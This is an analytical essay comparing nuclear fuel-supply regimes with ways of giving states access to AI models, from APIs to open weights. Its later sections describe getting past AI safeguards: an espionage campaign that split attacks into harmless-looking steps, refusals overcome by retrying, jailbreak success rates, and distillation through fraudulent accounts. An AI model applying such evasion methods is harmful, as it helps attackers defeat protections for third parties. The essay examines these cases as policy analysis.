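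The Treaty of Almelo requires a government to tell the Joint Committee "without delay" of any suspected leak from the shared work, but Britain found out late. A minister's answer in Hansard (1979) shows that the committee discussed the allegations about Khan only in June 1979. The following January, an MP asked the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, why the Dutch had taken four years to tell Britain. According to Hansard (1980), she replied that the Dutch confidential report covered, among other matters, how far Dutch officials had understood the significance of Khan's activities.

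According to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*, the Dutch investigators did not establish beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secrets, but they found it plausible that Pakistan had obtained them through him. In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison. An appeal court overturned the verdict in 1985 because he had never properly received the summons.

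Khan only had to read and copy the design, so inspectors counting uranium at Almelo would have found nothing missing. Shared ownership also did little to protect the design, because central custody is only as secure as the least careful firm that has to work with the technology. Britain and Germany depended on the security of a Dutch subcontractor that they did not supervise, and the committee with the veto could not block the copying because it did not know about it.

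Even with the drawings, Pakistan had to buy equipment abroad, including 6,200 steel tubes and the inverters that control centrifuge motors, and it needed years to get the machines working. Stricter export controls could have slowed it down after the theft.

The damage spread beyond Pakistan. In 2004 Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology to North Korea, Libya and Iran, according to Kernenergie in Nederland. Iran never got any uranium from Eurodif, but the first centrifuges it installed at its Natanz plant descended from a design by Urenco, a European company in which it had no share.

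### Shares without technology at Angarsk

Russia's International Uranium Enrichment Centre at Angarsk, in Siberia, offers foreign governments a share in the business without giving them access to the enrichment technology. President Vladimir Putin proposed a network of such centres in January 2006, while Russia was trying to persuade Iran to enrich on Russian soil. Russia and Kazakhstan founded the centre in May 2007. They incorporated it that September as a joint venture between their state nuclear companies, according to Loukianova's *The International Uranium Enrichment Center at Angarsk*.

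Shareholders get assured access to enrichment, and the IAEA's *International Uranium Enrichment Centre* stresses that the project does not restrict their own fuel-cycle programmes. At first the centre had no centrifuges. It placed orders with the Russian plant next door, according to PIR Center's *International Uranium Enrichment Centre in Angarsk and International Assurances of Supply* (2022).

Few countries joined Russia's uranium enrichment centre. Oneindia's *Russia touts Siberian uranium enrichment centre* (2007) reported that by August 2007 the centre had attracted only Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Armenia, and that Iran had shown little interest. Armenia formally joined in February 2008, and Ukraine completed its purchase of a 10% share in October 2010, according to Kyiv Post (2010). Russia had planned to reduce its stake to 51%, as World Nuclear News' *Ukraine readies for International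 Enrichment Centre* noted, but with so few partners it kept 70%.

None of the three countries looked likely to build a national enrichment plant. Kazakhstan mines a lot of uranium and wanted to sell it in a more processed form. Ukraine and Armenia already ran Soviet-designed reactors on Russian fuel. Ukraine had also promised not to enrich at home, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia, Ukraine may set up JV to enrich uranium on Russian territory*. Ukraine had done everything the designers of these schemes could have wanted when Russia, its supplier, invaded. Its share in Angarsk didn't help it in that crisis, and it relied on Urenco instead.

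| Partner and company | Share | Access to the technology | Power over decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands in Urenco | One third | Yes, for cleared staff | Veto |
| France in ETC | Half, through Areva | None through its shares | Veto, through the government committee |
| Iran in Eurodif | 10%, indirectly | None | Not enough to obtain its uranium |
| Ukraine in Angarsk | 10% | None | Little, against a Russian majority |

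France's experience shows that a partner can do without the centrifuge design if it has an enrichment plant at home and a veto. Iran and Ukraine had neither, so the value of their shares depended entirely on their relations with the host government.

### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is the best example of a country renouncing enrichment and benefiting from it. It announced in 2008 that it would not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel at home, and banned both by law in 2009. It made the same commitment in a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States that took effect in December 2009. If the UAE broke that commitment, the United States could end cooperation and demand the return of what it had supplied. The UAE also had to bring the Additional Protocol into force before American exports could begin.

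In return for renouncing enrichment, the UAE got access to American nuclear technology and, just as important, to South Korean reactors that contained some of that technology. A group led by the Korean utility KEPCO won a contract of about $20 billion in December 2009 to build four reactors at Barakah. The last began commercial operation in 2024, and together they supply about a quarter of the country's electricity. The UAE relied on the market for fuel, signing six contracts in 2012, worth about $3 billion, with suppliers that included Urenco, Areva and Russia's Tenex.

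The UAE gave up little commercially by renouncing enrichment. Barakah's 5,600 megawatts need roughly 780,000 SWU a year, a little over half the demand needed to justify a national enrichment plant under the ten-reactor rule of thumb. The government also wanted good relations with Washington and a quick start to its nuclear program, and the promise helped with both. American officials called the terms the "gold standard" and hoped other countries would accept them. So far only Taiwan has made an equivalent binding commitment to the United States.

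The UAE insisted on some protection against others getting a better deal. Under an agreed minute, its terms must be no less favourable than those the United States gives any other Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons. If one of those countries gets better terms, the UAE can ask for the details and for talks about amending its own agreement. The clause doesn't automatically release the UAE from its promise not to enrich, and the domestic ban would remain until the UAE repealed it.

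Once the Saudi agreement of July 2026 takes effect, the UAE will have good grounds for such a request, because that agreement allows enrichment under conditions. Even if the UAE never makes one, under the clause each later concession to a neighbour puts the UAE's renunciation in doubt, a drawback for Washington that must have been clear in 2009. A country that held out for longer also ends up with more freedom than the one that agreed first.

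### Russian fuel for Bushehr

Russia agreed in 1995 to finish building Iran's reactor at Bushehr. According to McGoldrick, Russia's atomic energy minister also secretly agreed that year to supply a centrifuge plant. After the United States found out and protested, Russia promised to limit its nuclear cooperation with Iran to the reactor while it was under construction. Some Russian organisations still continued to help Iranian research centres.

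Under a contract signed in February 2005, Russia supplies finished fuel for Iran's Bushehr reactor and takes the spent fuel back. Iran gets electricity without needing an enrichment plant, and it doesn't keep the plutonium that forms in the fuel. The United States had opposed the reactor for years but later accepted it on these terms. When the first fuel arrived in December 2007, President George W. Bush argued that Iran no longer needed to enrich uranium.

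Iran had begun enriching at Natanz the year before, and it did not stop. It said it needed the uranium for reactors it planned to build later. By 2010 it was enriching to nearly 20%, and in 2021 it reached 60%, far above what any power reactor uses.

Bushehr is a fairly strong test of the idea that supplying fuel removes the motive to enrich, although the fuel contract never required Iran to give up enrichment. Iran had a working supplier, a delivered first core and an agreed way to dispose of the waste, but none of this changed the programme at Natanz. Sanctions and negotiations had more effect. In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted a 3.67% limit on enrichment for 15 years. It began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, a year after the United States withdrew.

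### A shared plant for Iran

In 2025 negotiators tried to combine these ideas in a regional consortium. Iran would own an enrichment plant jointly with Arab neighbours such as Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which would receive some of the fuel and could watch what Iran was doing. The New York Times reported in May that Iran had raised the idea in talks mediated by Oman. An American proposal at the end of that month also included a consortium and, according to Axios, would have let Iran enrich uranium to a low level in the meantime.

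The two sides disagreed about where to build the plant. Washington wanted enrichment in Iran to end once the consortium was running. Iranian officials wanted the shared plant on Iranian soil, and said a consortium could add to national enrichment but not replace it. On 4 June the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, rejected the American proposal.

Location mattered so much because each side feared a different kind of seizure. Iran would control a plant on its own soil if the partners fell out, while a plant abroad could leave Iran without its share of the enriched uranium, as happened with Eurodif. Black-box supply, which eases this problem elsewhere, would have helped little because Iran already knew how to build centrifuges. Foreign staff would have made cheating at the shared plant riskier but would not have ruled out a secret plant somewhere else.

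Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, two days before the next scheduled round of talks. On 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and a nuclear site at Isfahan. An Iranian official revived the consortium idea in February 2026, on condition that the United States recognise a right to enrich. The United States and Israel attacked again at the end of that month, and a longer war followed.

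The bombing changed what the negotiations were about. When the first attack began, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, by the IAEA's estimate, and inspectors have not been able to account for it since. Enriching uranium to 60% takes about 98% of the work needed to reach 90%, according to the separative-work formula with the same assumptions as for reactor fuel. The stock would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, which a small hidden plant could do. A consortium to produce future reactor fuel would not locate or remove this uranium.

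In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that gave them 60 days to reach a comprehensive agreement, but they missed the deadline. In September, *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock* (Harisi, 2026) reported that Iran had offered to dilute its highly enriched uranium and transfer it to a third party. By November its position seemed to have hardened. *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (Reuters, 2026) quoted an official as saying that Iran would discuss a new nuclear proposal only after Washington had met seven demands. Later that month the foreign minister was open to a deal on the stockpile if the uranium stayed in Iran, according to *Irán aceptaría un acuerdo con EEUU sobre su uranio enriquecido* (El Plural, 2026).

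As of early December, there is no agreement or consortium. Higashi (2026) writes in *An Iran-US deal is still possible* that mediators are still at work. The United States wants to settle everything at once, including the return of IAEA inspectors and the disposal of the highly enriched uranium, while Iran wants to proceed step by step. A shared plant could return in a later step, but both governments would first have to agree on what happens to the existing stock.

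### Does civil nuclear aid lead to weapons programmes?

Individual cases can be chosen to support either side, so political scientists have looked for a pattern across all countries. The best-known attempt is Matthew Fuhrmann's 2009 article "Spreading Temptation", in *International Security*. Fuhrmann coded more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civil nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000 to test whether countries with more agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme or acquire a bomb. Each observation was one country in one year.

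In the simplest comparison, countries with at least one civil nuclear cooperation agreement were about 500% more likely to start a weapons programme. The association held in regressions that controlled for factors such as wealth, industrial capacity and military disputes, and it was strongest for countries that faced security threats. Fuhrmann argues that civil aid trains scientists and lowers the expected cost of a bomb, which makes building one more tempting in a crisis.

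Even after a 500% increase, the absolute risk is low. Countries started weapons programmes in only 15 of the roughly 6,800 country-years in the data, or 0.22%. If a country's chance of starting one was 0.1% a year without an agreement, a 500% increase would raise it to 0.6%. With so few cases, the result depends heavily on how a researcher dates a handful of secret programmes.

Several critics replied in the same journal in 2010. Christoph Bluth argued that the causal link was weak, since most countries that receive civil aid never try to build a bomb. Matthew Kroenig, another critic, had found in separate research that the kind of aid that matters is "sensitive" assistance, meaning help with weapons design, weapons-grade material, or plants for enrichment and reprocessing. Reverse causation is also a problem, because a government that is already thinking about a bomb has an extra reason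 to sign civil agreements. This would produce the same correlation even if the aid had no effect. Fuhrmann tried to correct for this statistically, but a government's private intentions are hard to control for.

Later studies have not settled the dispute. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found in 2014 that countries receiving IAEA technical help related to the fuel cycle were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Nicholas Miller found in 2017 that countries with nuclear power programmes between 1954 and 2000 were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire them. Miller argues that a power programme adds technical capacity but also attracts scrutiny, and makes a country more vulnerable to sanctions because it has foreign supplies to lose. McGoldrick had also seen little evidence that choosing nuclear power makes a weapons programme more likely.

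These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. A cooperation agreement can cover anything from training courses to a reactor. Kroenig counted only the most dangerous transfers, and Miller counted power programmes. Kroenig's result seems the most useful for judging fuel supply, since it fits the history of Khan's customers and suggests that suppliers are right to worry most about enrichment and reprocessing technology. But none of the studies looks separately at countries that received only fuel, so they can't show whether a guaranteed supply would have kept any of those countries from building a plant.

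## How can states use an AI model without holding its weights?

Uranium suppliers had few ways to let a foreign government benefit from enrichment. They could sell it fuel or a share in a plant, or install centrifuges that it had promised not to open. AI developers have more choices, because they can send a model's answers over a network and set different limits for different customers. A government can use a model through a public service without holding any of the system itself, or download an open-weight model and stop depending on the developer. Arrangements in between let it control some things, such as the records of what its officials ask, without giving it free use of the weights.

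### Shevlane's case for structured access

*Structured access*, a 2022 paper by Toby Shevlane, sets out the idea behind most of these arrangements. A developer can offer a model's safe uses widely and withhold the dangerous ones if it has two kinds of control. Use controls limit who may use the model and for what. Modification controls stop users from getting around those limits by altering or reverse engineering the model.

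Both kinds of control work better when the model runs in the cloud, on computers the developer manages. The developer can refuse a request or change the rules the next day. If the model runs on the user's own hardware, a filter is software on a machine whose owner may want to remove it. In the cloud, developers can also give trusted users more access than the public gets, and customers can fine-tune a model without receiving its weights. For models that have to run locally, Shevlane considered encrypting the weights.

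Shevlane discusses the objection that structured access centralises power over AI. Foreign governments have an extra reason to worry, because the developer is under the jurisdiction of its own government.

In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) split each access decision into which part of the model to share, what people may do with it, and which groups may do so. They list four "access styles": sampling (getting outputs), inspecting, fine-tuning and modifying. They warn against treating access as a single scale from closed to open, since more access to one part of a model doesn't always make more uses possible. So a government with a good fine-tuning service but no weights may be able to change a model more than one that hosts the weights in a locked machine.

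### Using the provider's computers

With a public API, only the provider can inspect or alter the weights. It can also log every request, cut off a customer, or withdraw the model. The customer can keep its own copies of the exchanges and test how the model behaves, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes as partial "query access". But if the provider replaces the model with a new version, the customer cannot examine what changed inside it.

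The provider's government can also cut off access to a model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released days earlier. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards, according to Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*. Anthropic called the order disproportionate and disabled both models worldwide, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*. The shutdown presumably included US nationals because it is hard for a provider to sort users by nationality at short notice.

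Tiered access works in the same way technically, but the provider checks who each customer is and gives some of them more access. A national cybersecurity agency might get a stronger model, or one that helps analyse attack code the public version refuses to discuss. Anthropic did something like this in 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to a Mythos model for defensive security work. Vetting means the provider knows which customer to hold responsible. The customer gets better service but no more control, since the provider still keeps the logs and can cut off access. Someone also has to decide which governments to trust, and the long dispute over enrichment rights suggests that those left out will resent it.

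A provider can also customise a model for a customer. The customer uploads examples, such as legal documents or conversations in a national language, and the provider trains the model further on its own computers. The provider keeps the resulting weights and gives only that customer access to the customised model. The customer decides what the model should learn, but the provider can screen the examples or test the result before the customer uses it. The 2025 safety report gives OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example of this kind of fine-tuning, which is now an ordinary commercial service.

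For a small country, customisation may be the most valuable of the hosted options. Kembery and colleagues point out that restricting fine-tuning could especially hurt people who rely on languages with little training data. They also recommend that developers consider offering fine-tuning services because such services are reversible. A provider that discovers a problem can withdraw the service, but not weights that people have already downloaded. This reversibility is also a risk for the customer, because the provider can withdraw a model that a ministry has spent a year adapting.

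### Keeping the weights in the user's country

A developer could instead license an organisation in the user's country to hold the weights and serve local customers. The local operator can inspect the weights, fine-tune the model and keep the logs in the country. Both the operator and its government can switch the model off. The developer can cancel the licence, but this only works if the operator complies or the local courts enforce it. A licence therefore gives the user's country more control than any hosted service does.

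Cloud companies already offer a limited version of this. Amazon and Microsoft run other developers' closed models in data centres in many countries, so a customer can often keep its data within its own borders. But both companies are American, so US government orders would apply to them wherever their data centres are. No international body is known to license and inspect local operators.

Sealed hardware would put the weights in the user's country without letting anyone there read them. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the host's data centre. When the machine starts, its chips produce a signed report of the software they are running, a step known as attestation. The developer's system checks the report and, if nobody has tampered with the software, releases the decryption key. The chips then decrypt the weights inside protected memory that the host's staff can't read.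 Officials can then use the model locally, and the developer doesn't need to see their questions.

The host can always turn the machine off, and the developer can too if the software needs a licence that expires unless the developer regularly renews it. That control would be an advantage over black-box centrifuges, which a host could seize and keep running. But the length of the licence is difficult to choose, because a one-day licence would make the host almost as dependent as an API customer, while a one-year licence would give the developer little control until it expired.

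Simple versions of sealed hardware are on sale. Since 2025, Google has offered its Gemini models for customers' own data centres, on servers that can work without an internet connection. More ambitious versions may be a long way off. In 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* discussed chips that would prove to a regulator that they were operating legitimately and shut down if they were not. It called such controls highly speculative and warned that additions to chips would probably bring their own security risks. Unlike an outside hacker, a government that hosts the machine also has physical possession of it and plenty of time to attack it.

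States that can download a model's weights don't need any of these arrangements. Users can inspect and alter the model, keep their own logs or none, and run it for as long as they have the hardware. Nobody else can switch it off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can keep sensitive data on their own devices, and that groups that could never afford to train a leading model can adapt one. It warns that without open weights, communities in poorer regions risk exclusion from the benefits of AI. American, French and Chinese developers have all published weights. But an open-weight model isn't fully open, because the developer may keep back the training data and code, and examining the weights may not reveal what the model was trained on.

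| Arrangement | Who can inspect the weights | Who can alter the model | Who can log its use | Who can switch it off | In use in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider | Yes, widely |
| Tiered access | Provider, and any auditors it admits | Provider | Provider | Provider | Yes |
| Customisation by the provider | Provider | Provider, at the customer's request | Provider | Provider | Yes |
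| Licensed local operator | Operator | Operator, within its licence | Operator | Operator | Partly, through cloud companies |
| Sealed hardware | Provider | Provider, through updates | Host | Host, and the provider if the licence expires | Yes, in simple forms |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone | Anyone, on their own copy | Each user | Each user, for their own copy | Yes, widely |

A government can force any organisation on its territory to use these powers, so "provider" in the table often means the United States as well. A provider needs logs to detect someone using its model to plan an attack, but the same logs may show a foreign company what a finance ministry is worried about. Sealed hardware and local operators prevent this exposure by withholding much of the information the provider uses to detect misuse.

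### Belfield's two options

Haydn Belfield directly compared these choices with fuel supply in a paper written in September 2024 and posted in 2025. Belfield proposed a joint project in which the United States, its allies and leading companies would pay for an enormous computing cluster. Possible partners included Britain, France, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. The project could give users API access directly, or send the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in the participating countries, and those companies or agencies would offer their own APIs.

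Direct access carries less risk of theft or misuse. Belfield expected that participants might still want the weights, and that running the model in several places could be faster and more efficient. The project would also sell or transfer its chips to the licensed entities after training, to give them the hardware to run the model.

Belfield likened transferring weights to shipping low-enriched uranium (LEU), with an international AI agency inspecting the licensed entities as the IAEA inspects power stations. The inspections would differ, though, because a data centre that runs a model can usually fine-tune it on the same kind of chips, whereas a power station can't enrich its fuel. Nuclear suppliers could deliver fuel to a country with no centrifuges and know that it couldn't be enriched further there. In Belfield's scheme, every licensed entity would have the equipment for the equivalent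 dangerous step, fine-tuning, so inspectors would have to monitor how it used its computers.

They would also have to notice copying, which leaves the original in place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that leading models can reach terabytes, which may make unauthorised copies somewhat easier to detect. A one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the operator caps outgoing traffic at ten megabits per second, enough for a few hundred text answers every second, sending the file takes about nine days, and somebody is more likely to notice. The cap would not stop an employee from copying the file to a portable drive.

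Belfield took this problem seriously. In 2024 no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. That level is meant to stop cybercrime groups and insiders, and stopping a determined state takes level four or five. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which Belfield co-wrote, describes the same two ways of sharing a joint project's model, without the comparison to LEU, and calls secure transfer "an extremely challenging problem". It adds that the project might publish the weights if the risks seemed low enough, perhaps once better models existed.

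Allies would have less say in Belfield's project than the owners of Urenco have. The training cluster would be in the United States, and American agencies would be in charge of its security. Belfield thought the US government would probably make the decisions and notify or consult its partners, who could object or leave. Belfield's model was the F-35 fighter programme, in which partners' tiers reflect how much they pay, what technology they receive and when they get it. A partner with only API access would be in a similar position to Iran, which invested in the Eurodif plant but had no veto and nothing in its possession. A partner with a licensed entity would still have the weights on its own territory if relations broke down, which is a good reason for partners to want the weights and for the US government to hesitate to share them.

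Most of the countries that fuel banks were meant for would not be members of the allied project. In a footnote on access for poorer countries, Belfield suggests that they might bargain for a share of the benefits, since misuse on their territory could threaten rich countries too. Belfield leaves the terms of such a deal to further research. Belfield ranks the allied project above private and national ones for legitimacy and safety, but last for feasibility.

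### Are the weights the plant or the fuel?

People who compare AI access with nuclear fuel supply differ on what the weights correspond to. If API access is like selling fuel, the weights are like the enrichment plant, but Belfield treats the weights as the fuel.

Sastry and colleagues compare training to enrichment and the finished model, and therefore its weights, to enriched uranium. A model below some level of capability corresponds to LEU, and one above it to HEU. They acknowledge that the match is inexact, because chips process the data used in training and aren't themselves the material being transformed.

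| Nuclear side | API access as fuel supply | Sastry and colleagues | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plant | The weights, and the computers that run them | The data centre used for training | The joint project's training cluster |
| Reactor fuel | The model's answers | A model below some level of capability | The weights sent to licensed entities |
| Bomb material | Answers that help with dangerous tasks | A model above that level | A copied model, or one fine-tuned for dangerous uses |
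| Power station | The user's own business or ministry | No counterpart given | The licensed entity |
| Electricity | Whatever the user does with the answers | No counterpart given | The answers that the licensed entity sends to users (implied) |

The advice depends on whether model weights are compared to an enrichment plant or to nuclear fuel. If they resemble a plant, the nuclear record favours keeping them in the supplier's country, because suppliers have been very reluctant to export enrichment technology and A. Q. Khan's spread of stolen centrifuge designs showed the danger of a leak. If they resemble fuel, the record offers a precedent for exporting them under inspection, as suppliers have routinely done with fuel for decades.

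Model weights partly resemble both nuclear fuel and an enrichment plant. Like fuel, they are a finished product, and having them doesn't enable a country to train the next model from scratch. But they resemble a plant in that using them doesn't use them up. A supplier that has shipped weights therefore can't put pressure on a customer by withholding the next load, as a fuel supplier can, though it can withhold the next model. For deciding what is safe to export, the plant seems the better comparison, because the holder can copy the weights and alter what they produce.

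Belfield's mapping also has an implication for API access that the paper doesn't state. If weights are fuel and answers are electricity, a country that uses a foreign API is importing electricity. The country has no fuel to divert, so nobody needs to inspect it, which makes API access safer for the supplier than selling LEU. But the customer is in a weaker position because it has no stockpile to use if the supplier cuts it off. When the United States stopped licensing fuel for Tarapur, India had months of fuel in hand and kept the reactors running at reduced power, while Anthropic's foreign customers had no such stock in June 2026.

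### Is AI too different from nuclear technology?

Some critics think the whole comparison with nuclear governance is a mistake. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) concluded that the nuclear model "would not work at all well". AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes a more detailed case, arguing that AI is useful for almost everything, its ingredients are hard to restrict, and its strategic value increases gradually.

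Nuclear technology has one main civil use and one main military use, and nuclear power provides less than 10% of the world's energy. AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the combustion engine. Sastry and colleagues concede that enriched uranium has much narrower possible uses than a capable model. AI's wider range of uses is a serious problem for any scheme to supply it only for peaceful purposes. A supplier can set the enrichment of a fuel load at 4.95%, but a model that is good at finding software flaws can help both defenders and attackers. Most countries can manage without nuclear power, so the offer of reactor fuel was never worth very much to them. Access to the best AI models could be worth much more, which would give suppliers a better offer to make and customers more reason to fear a cut-off.

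The argument about ingredients is that nuclear control works as an export cartel, and a cartel has to supply something that outsiders can't get elsewhere. According to AI Frontiers, AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. Advanced chips are the nearest candidate, but smugglers have already taken many of them to China, and Chinese companies may eventually make their own. Others are more optimistic. A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists stresses that nuclear explosions and large language models both need finite physical inputs. According to Sastry and colleagues, each sensitive item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, whereas some steps in making AI chips depend on a single company.

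Both sides are right about different periods, since the chip supply chain is unusually concentrated today but may not stay that way over the next decade. A supplier of hosted access, though, doesn't need a cartel to exclude people, because it can refuse anyone the use of its own model. It can't control whether they find another model that is nearly as good. AI Frontiers makes this point about open models, and the case for central supply depends heavily on how far those models lag behind the supplier's.

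The third reason is that nuclear weapons have a clearer threshold than AI. Even one crude bomb changes a country's position in the world, so governments have a definite line to defend. One mediocre AI model changes very little, and each improvement adds something, though AI Frontiers allows that superintelligence might be an exception. Gradual improvement could make sharing easier, since a supplier could offer most countries a slightly weaker model that still gives them much of the benefit. But it makes inspection harder. An inspector can measure whether a uranium sample is above or below the 20% enrichment line between LEU and HEU, even though that line is only a convention. There is no agreed unit for measuring what Sastry and colleagues call "some level of capability". *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) similarly criticizes proposals for an "IAEA for AI", saying they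 could copy the agency's institutional form "without its epistemic foundation".

AI Frontiers prefers bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. This approach is sensible for most uses of AI. It helps less when a developer has a model that seems too dangerous to release but very valuable to other countries, which is the case central supply is meant for. AI Frontiers is unsure whether such dangers are real.

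Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, defends comparing AI to nuclear technology while acknowledging the differences. Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI and found that many don't depend on the two being closely similar. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence, which can help describe how competition over AI differs from the Cold War. Some use old proposals like the Acheson–Lilienthal plan to show that governments have seriously considered very ambitious ideas. Others look for mistakes to avoid. Hatz thinks the differences make the comparison useful when they show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, since that is also a lesson.

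This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it only partly answers AI Frontiers' objection to building policy on that history. Hatz agrees that copying a nuclear institution directly would require a much closer match. The review also included only works that used a nuclear case or theory to make recommendations for AI, so most of their authors had presumably already decided that the comparison was worth making. A precedent can also make bad proposals respectable, as well as bold ones.

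The comparison can also support different policies. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to models may undermine safety, yet it takes the IAEA as a model for international oversight. It also cites earlier work on the NPT's bargain, in which countries get peaceful technology if they accept safeguards. Someone can therefore support something like the IAEA for AI and still oppose limiting the weights to a few holders.

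A cautionary lesson in Hatz's review applies to Belfield's project. Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that rivals won't regard similar AI proposals as fair either. Belfield's project would keep the most advanced chips and training runs under American leadership and exclude China. Belfield expects China to object and hopes that inspections of the project would reassure it, but a similar offer of inspections in 1946 didn't stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb.

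## Does withholding the weights withhold the dangerous capability?

Reactor fuel can't explode as supplied. A customer who wanted a bomb would first have to enrich it further, which takes a plant that inspectors can look for. With an AI model there may be no further step. If someone asks for code that breaks into a hospital's computers and the model writes it, that code is already dangerous. A model running as an agent, which carries out tasks using software tools, can also do the break-in itself.

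A provider that keeps the weights still relies on model safeguards to stop customers from getting dangerous help through the ordinary service. The nuclear equivalent would be an enrichment plant that could ship weapons-grade uranium, enriched to 90%, as easily as reactor fuel enriched to 5%, and whose staff had to infer each customer's purpose from the order. Even if the safeguards were perfect, outsiders could train another model on the answers, steal the weights, or get a similar model from someone else.

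### Misuse through the interface

Providers defend a hosted model in layers. They train it to refuse certain requests, and they run separate filters on its inputs and outputs. They can limit their strongest models to customers whose identity they have checked. Staff also monitor accounts and close those that show suspicious patterns.

Attackers have got through these layers. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. That autumn it reported a cyber espionage campaign that it blamed on a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had tried to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. It presented its work as legitimate security testing and split it into steps that each looked harmless. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, an American consultancy that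 sells cyber defence, describes the campaign as the first large-scale one "conducted almost entirely by AI".

Anthropic's monitoring caught the espionage campaign in September 2025, and the company closed the accounts and warned the targets, but some of the break-ins had already happened. Nuclear inspectors usually have more time to respond, because diverted reactor fuel still has to be made into a weapon.

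Malicious requests are hard to filter because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing, and because attackers are rare among a provider's customers. Suppose a provider receives a billion requests a day, of which 1,000 are malicious, and its filter stops 99% of those while wrongly blocking 0.1% of the rest. The filter would stop 990 malicious requests and miss ten, but it would also block about a million innocent ones. Staff reviewing the blocked requests would find only about one malicious request in every thousand.

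The provider's best advantage is being able to see repeated attempts. If each malicious request had a 1% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker would need about 100 tries on average, and that many refusals on one account would be a strong sign of misuse. The real odds are worse for the provider, because an attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse it. When someone downloads a model and runs it themselves, the provider can't see their attempts. Britain's AI Security Institute tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the model occasionally refused requests, but testers overcame the refusals with a few repeat attempts.

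Some direct evidence suggests that hosted safeguards make a difference. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared Claude with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but none worked on Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and they tested only simple techniques. More determined people have more success. The American officials behind the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models had reportedly found ways around those models' safeguards.

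Identity checks seem to work best when there are few customers. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting software flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The defenders that Anthropic admitted to Project Glasswing in April 2026 used its Mythos Preview model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. A provider can't vet millions of ordinary customers this way, and people have opened false accounts in large numbers.

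### Training a copy on the answers

In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains another model to answer similarly. Laboratories routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. A competitor that does it without permission gets around central custody, because it ends up with weights that have some of the original model's abilities.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It said they had generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in violation of Anthropic's ban on access from China. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and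 MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*. MiniMax and Moonshot mostly wanted examples of programming and software tool use, while DeepSeek wanted step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI had similarly accused DeepSeek earlier that month in a memo to a US congressional committee.

These are allegations by competitors, and outsiders can't check the account records behind them. If Anthropic's figures are right, though, they show why distillation is hard to stop. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. Commercial proxy services spread the traffic over many accounts, so Anthropic had to link the accounts before it could detect a campaign.

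It's less clear how much the three firms gained. If each answer contained 1,000 tokens (pieces of words), 16 million answers would total 16 billion tokens. DeepSeek pre-trained its V3 model, released in 2024, on nearly 15 trillion tokens, about 900 times as many. So distillation on this scale can't replace pre-training, and a distiller still needs a lot of chips and data of its own. But it could help a lot with the later stages of training, which need far fewer examples. In January 2025 DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples to give smaller models some of the reasoning ability of its own R1 model.

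A provider can limit how much each customer uses, look for accounts that behave alike, and show a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. These measures also inconvenience honest customers. Filters help too, because a model that refuses to write attack code supplies no examples of it. But much of what a hacker needs is ordinary programming skill, and a provider can't withhold good programming answers without withholding the benefit it set out to share.

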